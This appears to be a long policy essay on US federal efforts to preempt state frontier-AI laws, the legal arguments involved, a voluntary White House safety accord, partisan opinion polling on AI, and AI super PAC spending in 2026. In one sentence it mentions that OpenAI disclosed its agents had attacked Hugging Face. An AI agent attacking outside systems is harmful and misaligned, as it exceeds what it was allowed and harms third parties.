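The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026. It did not sue anyone at first, partly because under the order the Commerce Department was expected to start by identifying laws to challenge, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

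Commerce had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, it had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 could easily fall into the second category. S&P Global reported that two Republican House members, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked Commerce to add New York's RAISE Act because it made the state a "de facto national regulator". Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that Commerce had still not published or announced anything, and the department does not appear to have done so since.

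The Justice Department has supported two lawsuits brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. It joined the first, against Colorado, in April. In August it filed a statement of interest in the second, which challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the government give its opinion without becoming a party to the case.

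Minnesota was a surprising target because, as Levy reported, the White House had said it would leave alone state laws that protect consumers and children. Bullock had warned that the order's exemption for child safety covered only its proposals for Congress, so the department could still sue over child safety laws. The department does not appear to have challenged any of the three frontier laws in court.

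### Withholding federal money

Bullock thought the threat to federal grants was the part of the order most likely to influence state legislators. The threat mainly concerned the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, the $42 billion fund that had featured in the 2025 moratorium fight. After the Trump administration made states choose cheaper ways to connect homes, about $21 billion was left over. States hoped to spend much of it on things other than building networks (non-deployment uses). The order directed Commerce to deny this money, as far as the law allowed, to any state with a law on the department's list.

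News From The States reported that New Mexico was still waiting for $293 million, or 43% of its BEAD funding, which it wanted to use to train workers and connect schools and libraries, among other things. Poor rural states need this money much more than California or New York does. Bullock quotes two conservative writers, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had made the same point about the 2025 moratorium. The threat to BEAD funding was therefore weakest against the states that had passed frontier laws.

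States would have a reasonable case if Commerce carried out the threat. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money and said nothing about AI laws. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar Transportation Department grant conditions, which required states to help enforce immigration law. But the BEAD statute gives Commerce unusual protection. In cases brought under it, a court can overturn the department's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that withholding money over AI laws falls outside the statute, and Bullock thought the outcome was uncertain.

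So far there has been nothing to sue over. About 160 state legislators from both parties asked Commerce to release the money, according to the trade site Telecompetitor. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department offered part of it for another round of network building and left other uses for later guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that the states were still waiting at the end of that month. While Commerce withholds the money from every state, no state can get it sooner by repealing an AI law.

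The order also directed every federal agency to consider whether it could refuse discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, or make those states promise not to enforce them while the grant lasted. This could involve far more money, since state and local governments receive about $1 trillion a year in federal grants, more than a quarter of it discretionary. But the order set no deadline for the review, and in June Levy found no indication that the administration had withheld any money over an AI law.

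### New uses for old statutes

The order also gave instructions to two independent commissions. It directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This was the order's most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC's 90-day period for doing so begins only when Commerce publishes its list, so it has apparently not begun. FedScoop reported that the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, told Congress he would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes".

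In a notice that September, the FCC had already asked about preempting state AI laws. A week after Trump's order, 24 state attorneys general objected to the inquiry, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). They have the stronger legal argument, because the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock cites a paper by Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who thought the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed.

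The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had to explain when its statute overrides state laws on truthful AI outputs. It published a proposal in July 2026, almost four months late. The FTC reasoned that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological reasons. Under the proposal, federal law implicitly overrides a state law that forces a company to do this, to the extent that the two conflict.

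The FTC's example was the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the proposal would have the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, though a company could cite it in court. The FTC took comments until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

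Finally, Trump told his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress to enact. They produced one, but it has no legal effect unless Congress passes it.

### How state legislatures responded

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. The following May, Illinois legislators from both parties passed a frontier AI law almost unanimously. Mary Edly-Allen, its sponsor in the state senate, told Levy, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

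By New York University's count, states enacted slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the number of states that enacted any fell by ten. The order may have discouraged some states from legislating. But Texas and the other states whose legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years had no regular session in 2026, which could explain much of the fall. The order's effect is also hard to measure because no count includes the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce.

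### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down state laws that favour local companies over outsiders. If a law treats them alike, a court may still ask whether its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

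The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. The case is a close parallel to AI because outside producers had to change how they worked to sell in California, and the Court did not consider that enough to make the law unconstitutional.

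SB 53 does not favour Californian companies, and if anything it burdens them most, because so many large developers have their headquarters there. An opponent would therefore have to rely on the *Pike* test. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that laws like the RAISE Act burden the national market and are unlikely to make anyone much safer. But New York's legislators disagreed with the firm about the benefits, and Bullock doubts that a federal court would substitute its own judgement for theirs. The costs of SB 53 are also modest.

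The argument would be stronger against the computing limits in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, which would affect customers everywhere. The state could reply that it treated all developers alike and was trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the burden on other states would no longer be small.

### The free speech argument

The First Amendment protects people from laws that make them speak as well as from laws that silence them. Courts usually let a government require a business to state plain facts about its products, such as the ingredients in food. They are much more suspicious of laws that require a business to give an opinion on a disputed subject.

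In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that part of a California law on social media probably violated the First Amendment. The law made platforms report how they defined and dealt with material such as hate speech and disinformation. The ruling is an awkward precedent for SB 53, which also requires technology companies to describe their policies on a contested subject. A developer that does not believe in catastrophic risk could object to having to publish a document about it.

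SB 53 has some protection against this objection. It requires a developer to describe its own approach to catastrophic risks without prescribing one, so a sceptical company can say it considers the risks small. It also concerns the safety of the company's own product, unlike the social media law, which concerned what other people could say online.

The incident reporting rules look even safer, because businesses routinely send governments such short, confidential, factual reports. If a court found a First Amendment problem in SB 53, it could strike down part of the safety framework requirement and leave incident reporting in place.

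### The argument from federal law

The order also directed the task force to argue that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. This is currently the weakest argument against SB 53, because Congress has passed no law on frontier safety for it to conflict with. The FTC's theory about deception does not strengthen this argument, because SB 53 does not require companies to change a model's answers. SB 53 also forbids companies to make false statements about catastrophic risk, so complying with it should make them less likely to deceive the public.

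Companies could make this argument without waiting for the Justice Department. As of December 2025, Bullock knew of no company that had used it to challenge the most prominent state AI laws, and he took this as a sign that the new task force would find few good cases. The legal position would change if Congress passed a federal standard or gave an agency clear authority to write one.

### The Colorado case

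The Colorado law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job, and had nothing to do with frontier safety. It required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination and to meet disclosure and reporting duties. After several delays, it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April. It argued that the law was too vague, compelled speech and regulated companies outside Colorado, according to LawFuel. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. Its own argument rested on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.

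Suppose a bank's AI system does not use race but approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The department argued that the law would push the developer to close this gap by taking race into account, and that doing so would itself be discrimination. It also objected to an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination.

The first half of this argument is open to doubt because the law prohibited only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. Bullock had made this point against the theory the FTC later adopted. If another valid law already made a difference illegal, Colorado's law added little. The exemption was probably easier to attack.

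Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred the state from punishing violations until at least two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado had agreed to pause the law, and the judge had not found it unconstitutional, though some accounts described the order as a court blocking the law.

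Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and it became law on 14 May. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the new law as narrower and based on notice to consumers. xAI then had 28 days to amend its complaint to challenge the new version, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The privacy group EPIC thought the changes might make some or all of the original claims moot. No court appears to have ruled on the merits since.

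This is the closest thing to a victory that the order has produced, and it probably owed much to local politics. Governor Polis had disliked the law from the day he signed it, and legislators had already tried to revise it. The lawsuit gave them another reason to do so. The suit offers little help to opponents of SB 53, because that law has nothing to do with race or sex and the Justice Department's equal protection argument cannot apply to it.

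### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

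A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force deals with the companies. In November the Justice Department created a group to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases and to act as its main link to that force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). January's litigation task force had existed only to challenge state laws, so the administration was now putting at least some of its effort into the technology itself.

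The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, after the force met with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and the table compares them with the state laws.

| | White House Accord | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The six that signed | Any developer above the compute threshold, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue |
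| Safety rules | A roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | A published safety framework that the company must follow |
| Internal oversight | A safety team by 31 December; the companies "aim" for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January | Illinois auditors will assess internal controls |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work | Illinois only, every year from 2028 |
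| Incident reports to government | None among the dated commitments | Required in all three states |
| Whistleblower protection | None among the dated commitments | California and Illinois, for some staff |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |

The biggest difference is that a company can leave the accord whenever it likes. It could also meet the deadlines while doing very little, for example by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving the auditor nothing to examine until the summer. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see the company's documents. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, but the state laws will apply to them if they pass the thresholds.

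The accord goes further than the states in some respects. It gets companies to hire auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins, and it calls for board members to take an interest in safety. A company that depends on the federal government for contracts or export licences may also worry more about annoying the president than about a $1 million fine, at least while he cares about the subject.

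The accord is a voluntary agreement, not federal law, so it does not preempt state laws. State law could make parts of it enforceable. If OpenAI copied the accord's minimum standards into its SB 53 framework and then ignored them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, even though the White House could not.

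## How far AI safety has become a partisan issue

AI safety has become partly partisan. Since 2024 the Republican Party's national leaders have opposed most AI regulation, and Democrats have sponsored most of the bills. But many Republican state legislators have voted for frontier AI laws, and most voters in both parties want stricter rules.

An issue can be partisan in how legislators vote, what party leaders say or what each party's voters think, and these don't always match. A Republican voter in Illinois may want tighter control of AI companies, support a president who resists it, and have a state representative who voted for SB 315.

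### How positions come to line up with parties

In partisan sorting, positions on an issue come to line up with party membership. In the usual account, it begins when prominent leaders of the two parties publicly take opposing positions. Allied interest groups, donors and news outlets repeat those positions, which makes it riskier for other politicians in the party to disagree. Voters who had no firm view then tend to adopt their party's.

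Voters who have no opinion on AI regulation may adopt one from the partisan messages they hear. For example, a Republican voter who has never thought about rules for AI companies might hear the president say that slowing AI down would help China, then hear the same argument from a radio host and in a fundraising email. If a pollster asked her about AI a month later, she could well oppose such rules. Her Democratic neighbour, who has heard that the president is doing favours for technology billionaires, might support them.

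If AI is following this pattern, the gap between the parties' voters should have opened after their leaders divided and should be widest on questions where a leader has taken a well-known position. Even this evidence would be suggestive at best, because politicians also adapt to what their voters think.

### What party leaders have said

In 2023, leading members of both parties wanted to regulate AI. That May, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led a hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government license the most powerful models. By September, the two had proposed a licensing system run by an independent body.

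President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave Republicans something to oppose. Their 2024 election platform promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety". *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) quotes this remark as a sign of the change.

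The administration also quarrelled publicly with Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour it, and blamed it for the wave of state bills. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about military contracts, but it put the president in conflict with the AI company best known for talking about safety. Anthropic still signed the White House Accord alongside its competitors seven months later.

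Trump's position has been fairly steady. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC* that he has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

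Party leaders have divided over AI, but no Democrat has defined the Democratic position in the same way. Newsom vetoed one frontier bill and signed the next, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after weakening it, and senior House Democrats opposed SB 1047. Democrats are the main sponsors of the strictest federal bills, but for most of this period voters would have struggled to find a simple party line on AI.

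### How state legislators vote

Jacobson and her colleagues studied four state AI laws from 2019 to 2022 to learn what makes a new issue partisan. Idaho's Republican legislature voted unanimously in 2019 to open up the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill's sponsor had first presented it as a way to prevent racial bias. When his colleagues objected, he emphasised transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias.

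In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set civil rights and consumer groups against insurers and passed on a party-line vote. Some of the Republicans who had opposed it supported a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition. Six academics had supported that bill, and only two witnesses had spoken against it.

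Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can trigger a partisan fight: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. Frontier AI laws avoid several of these triggers because they have little to do with race or policing and mostly require companies to disclose information.

The researchers also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans favoured looser oversight or self-regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and none were from California, so these figures are rough.

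The votes on frontier bills fit this picture reasonably well. Published totals don't always show how each party voted, but they are enough to calculate the minimum number of votes each party contributed. New York's Senate had 41 Democrats in June 2025, so at least 17 of the 58 votes for the RAISE Act came from Republicans.

| Bill and chamber | Date | Vote | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
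| SB 1047, California Assembly | August 2024 | 48–16 | 2 of 17 |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate | June 2025 | 58–1 | At least 17 of 22 |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly | June 2025 | 119–22 | At least 16 of 47 |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate | May 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 of 19 |
| SB 315, Illinois House | May 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 of 40 |

The vote on SB 1047, held before Trump returned to office, was the earliest and most partisan of these votes, and the vote on SB 315 was the latest and least partisan. These legislators moved closer together while national leaders moved apart. One reason may be that SB 315 required less of companies than SB 1047 did and had OpenAI's support.

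However, Republicans in the New York and Illinois legislatures are in the minority and may not be typical of their party. No Republican-controlled state has passed a comparable law. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislative leaders that it opposed the bill outright, and the bill did not pass.

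Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that agreement on mild rules can be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a disclosure law to head off stricter rules, while Democrats may see the same law as a first step. New York's RAISE Act 2.0, with its outside examiners and limits on computing power, would test this. If Republicans who voted for the first act oppose the second, the earlier agreement was shallower than it looked from the vote totals.

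### Party control and the fate of state bills

Democrats introduce most state AI bills. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) reports 173 bills from Democrats and 84 from Republicans in the 2025 sessions. Democrats held about 45% of state legislative seats, so the average Democratic legislator introduced roughly two and a half times as many AI bills as the average Republican.

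The same researchers then asked which kinds of state produce these bills. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 state bills using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. Two combinations went with many bills. One was a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, and the other was high incomes and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois have all four characteristics. Republican-leaning states, and states with older, poorer populations, introduced fewer bills.

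That study, published in January, explains who introduces bills. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), published by the same researchers in March, examines which bills pass and found much less clear patterns. Bills tended not to pass in states with a weak business environment or a less educated and technical workforce. They also tended not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states, where the researchers suspect that powerful technology companies slowed them down. Having a Democratic governor was the condition most strongly associated with bills avoiding outright failure, but many of those bills were still pending. The weakest pattern was that bills stalled where a Democratic governor faced a Republican-leaning electorate.

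A bill's subject may affect its chance of becoming law more than party control does. Of 114 bills on what the researchers call responsible governance, 44 (39%) became law. For bills on transparency and trust, such as rules on deepfakes, 15.5% became law, and the share was even lower for bills protecting individuals.

The study counts bills as "not passed" even if they were still pending when the researchers stopped counting in October 2025. Its method can't measure how much each condition contributes, and many of its explanations are openly speculative. The tracker held fewer than 400 bills, while MultiState counted 1,208 in 2025 alone, so the results may depend on which bills the researchers included. Still, the findings agree with Brennen's figures for 2026, in which Republican trifectas were only slightly less likely than Democratic ones to enact an AI law. Party control is a fairly good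 predictor of who proposes AI rules but a rather poor one of whether any become law.

### Dissent in both parties

Republican senators and governors helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Several have since done more than defend states' right to legislate. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing. DeSantis proposed his own state AI rules that December, a week before Trump signed his order against state laws. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both want federal action on AI, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

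Conservative groups outside government have also objected. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* inserted the words "to AI companies" when it quoted that phrase.

Much of this Republican dissent is about children, workers, artists and states' rights more than catastrophic risk, so it is a less reliable source of support for frontier laws than it looks. Blackburn accepted a five-year moratorium after Cruz exempted laws on child safety and the use of a person's voice, though she withdrew her support a day later. A more careful bill could override SB 53 and still win over many of the Republicans who opposed the moratorium by protecting state laws on those subjects.

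Democratic dissenters have been closer to the industry, at least geographically. The best known are the California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. Governor Polis of Colorado, a former technology entrepreneur, supported a federal moratorium in 2025, even though it would have suspended a law he had signed. He and the California members argued that AI needed one national policy.

Democratic opposition to strict rules seems to be shrinking. Eight of California's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Two years later, California Democrats are among the main sponsors of the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which are both much stricter than SB 1047.

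### What voters thought before the parties divided

The best early baseline is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reported in the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*. After respondents were given a short definition of AI and some examples, 41% supported developing it, 22% were opposed, and most of the rest were neutral. Some 82% agreed that AI or robots "require careful management". 12% expected the effects of machines far more capable than those of the time to be extremely bad, possibly including human extinction.

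Democrats supported developing AI slightly more than Republicans did. They scored 0.20 standard deviations higher after allowing for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. If the answers had followed a bell curve, a Democrat picked at random would have been more supportive than an otherwise similar Republican about 56% of the time. The survey found no significant party difference in how important people thought it was to govern AI well.

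Zhang and Dafoe also asked Americans in 2018 whom they trusted to manage AI in the public interest. On average, respondents trusted state governments and the federal government equally (both scored 1.05) and technology companies somewhat more (1.33).

Democrats have become as worried about AI as Republicans since 2021. Pew Research Center found that 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life that year, rising to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, when it surveyed 5,023 adults. Republicans had once been about 15 points more worried than Democrats, but the two parties were level by 2025, according to Tech Brew (2025), which drew on the same research. Democratic concern began growing under Biden, so Trump's enthusiasm for AI can't have caused all of the increase.

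The Pew surveys also suggest that trust in government to regulate AI depends on who holds office. In 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats are normally more willing to let government regulate business, so many were presumably answering with Trump's administration in mind.

### Opinion in 2026

By autumn 2026 Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

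The partisan gap is smaller on regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported more regulation. The gap is smallest in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they cared more about safety or innovation.

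| Question | Poll and dates | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise safety over innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 80% | 77% | 73% | 7 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, published 21 October | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 |
| Support stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, six days to 5 October | 80% | not given | 61% | 19 |
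| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, in Labow, 24–28 September | 76% | not given | 54% | 22 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov, in YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 45% | 29% | 24 |
| Limit the building of data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, six days to 5 October | 69% | 55% | 43% | 26 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 4% | 15% | 40% | 36 |

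The widest gap is on the question that names Trump, as the theory of sorting predicts. But Republican voters have only partly adopted his position on AI. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety first, and more Republicans thought Trump prioritized innovation than thought he prioritized safety.

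Large majorities now take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62% of registered voters worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. These figures are far above the 12% Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018, but their survey asked what people expected to happen, and people are much more likely to worry about an outcome than to expect it.

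Democrats and Republicans largely agree that the government should keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered this extremely or very important, with similar shares in each party. They disagree more over what to give up for it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the US lead.

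Quinnipiac found much more one-sided opinion on a similar question, with 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The Politico question mentioned the possibility of falling behind, which seems to be what divides people. This gives opponents of a frontier bill good reason to talk about China and supporters good reason to talk about safety standards.

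Limits on data-centre construction divide the parties more than AI regulation in general does, though the 43% support among Republicans is still high for a restriction on business. The size of the divide also depends on the question asked. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered a poll on AI's environmental effects, while AP-NORC found the parties far apart on whether limiting environmental harm should be a government priority. Despite these differences, states led by each party had passed new restrictions on data centres by July. According to Brennen, who counted 28 data-centre laws enacted that year, this was a first.

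**Jobs and children.** In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, a larger share than said the same of foreign competition or illegal immigration. AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to protecting workers. On children, legislation is better evidence than polling. Both Democratic-led and Republican-led states have passed laws against AI-generated sexual images of children, and even Trump said in his order that his proposals to Congress should leave child-safety laws alone.

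A politician can win votes by attacking AI over electricity bills or lost jobs without having any view on safety frameworks. Public anger about data centres may help a frontier AI bill by making AI companies unpopular, but a legislator could satisfy that anger by blocking a building permit instead.

Voters do not yet clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it and 21% trusted Republicans more, a difference well within the margin of error, while 39% trusted neither. Two other polls, released within a week of each other in September, favored different parties. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead.

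Many people may not have thought much about AI safety. In December 2025, only 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, according to Navigator Research. By October 2026 the figure was 21%, about the same as for crime or taxes but far below the 61% for inflation.

### Whether safety advocates should accept a party home

Some safety advocates would accept becoming part of the Democratic coalition, as environmentalists largely have. Others want to keep AI safety bipartisan, even if that means weaker bills.

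Party support is valuable because parties decide which bills get a hearing, supply staff and donors, and can punish members who vote against the party. A party with a trifecta can pass a law without the other party's votes, and all three frontier laws come from states with Democratic trifectas. Broad coalitions have been good at blocking measures such as the moratorium, but they have not yet got a frontier law through Congress.

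One party can repeal what the other enacts. Biden's AI executive order lasted less than fifteen months. Climate policy is a more sobering example because it involved a statute. Democrats passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 without any Republican votes. Republicans cut many of them back in the 2025 budget law, the same law from which senators removed the AI moratorium.

How much the risk of repeal matters depends on the alternative. Suppose one party can pass a safety law now, with an even chance that the other party repeals it after four years. On average, the law would be in force for six of the next eight years. A bipartisan version might last the full eight, but it would need a 75% chance of passing immediately to do as well. Nothing in Congress's record suggests odds that high, so on this simple reckoning advocates should take the partisan law.

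This calculation leaves out two things. A party-line law may turn the other party against AI safety as a whole, which would make later improvements harder and repeal more likely. One party also has to be able to pass the law alone. Democrats can do that in Sacramento but not in Washington, where they will still lack 60 votes in the Senate and face Trump's veto. Having one party adopt the issue therefore helps much more in a state where that party holds a trifecta than it does in Congress.

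This suggests working with Democrats in the states and with both parties in Washington, and many advocates do roughly that. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation is a former Democratic congressman, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI is a former Republican strategist. But state and federal politics are hard to separate. If Republicans in Congress see SB 53 and the RAISE Act as Democratic laws, they will have another reason to override them.

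Advocates may not get to choose whether AI safety becomes partisan. Jacobson and colleagues say early AI bills won votes from both parties partly because the parties had no settled positions and few lobbyists were paying attention. Both conditions become less true as the issue grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned of catastrophe from AI, thinks it is not most Americans' main concern and should not be, according to the report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll. A safety campaign needs enough public attention to make legislators act, but growing attention will also make both parties want positions of their own.

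Staying bipartisan also weakens the laws. Nobody in the Illinois House voted against the state's audit requirement, which holds companies only to their own standards. The much stricter RAISE Act 2.0 may have to pass with Democratic votes alone.

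## AI money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest network wanted light regulation under a single national standard, and its main rival wanted stronger safeguards. The two fought hardest over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost in June. In November, Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans AI groups had backed in close races lost.

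### How super PACs try to influence policy

An American can give a candidate for Congress only a few thousand dollars per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt a candidate, as long as it does not coordinate with any campaign.

Donors hope to elect people who agree with them, but they may gain more by frightening sitting House members, because one new member changes little in a 435-seat chamber. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that AI political committees were partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

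If a super PAC spends $8 million to defeat a candidate who sponsored a strict AI bill, and 40 legislators drop plans for similar bills in response, the donors have paid $200,000 per dropped bill. But the threat is convincing only if the target loses and other politicians believe the advertising caused the loss. If the attacks make the target popular, legislators may conclude that fighting the AI industry would help their careers.

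The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this. Its super PAC, Fairshake, built up a very large fund to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward allies in both parties (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) credits Fairshake's 2024 spending with helping to pass a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies meant to hold a steady value. Trump also supported the industry, so it is hard to say how much the spending contributed.

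Advertisements paid for by these committees often leave out AI, the subject their donors care about. Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one AI committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Fortune (2026) found that AI and crypto groups in Illinois mostly promised Democratic voters that their candidates would fight Trump. A win after such a campaign is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

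### Leading the Future

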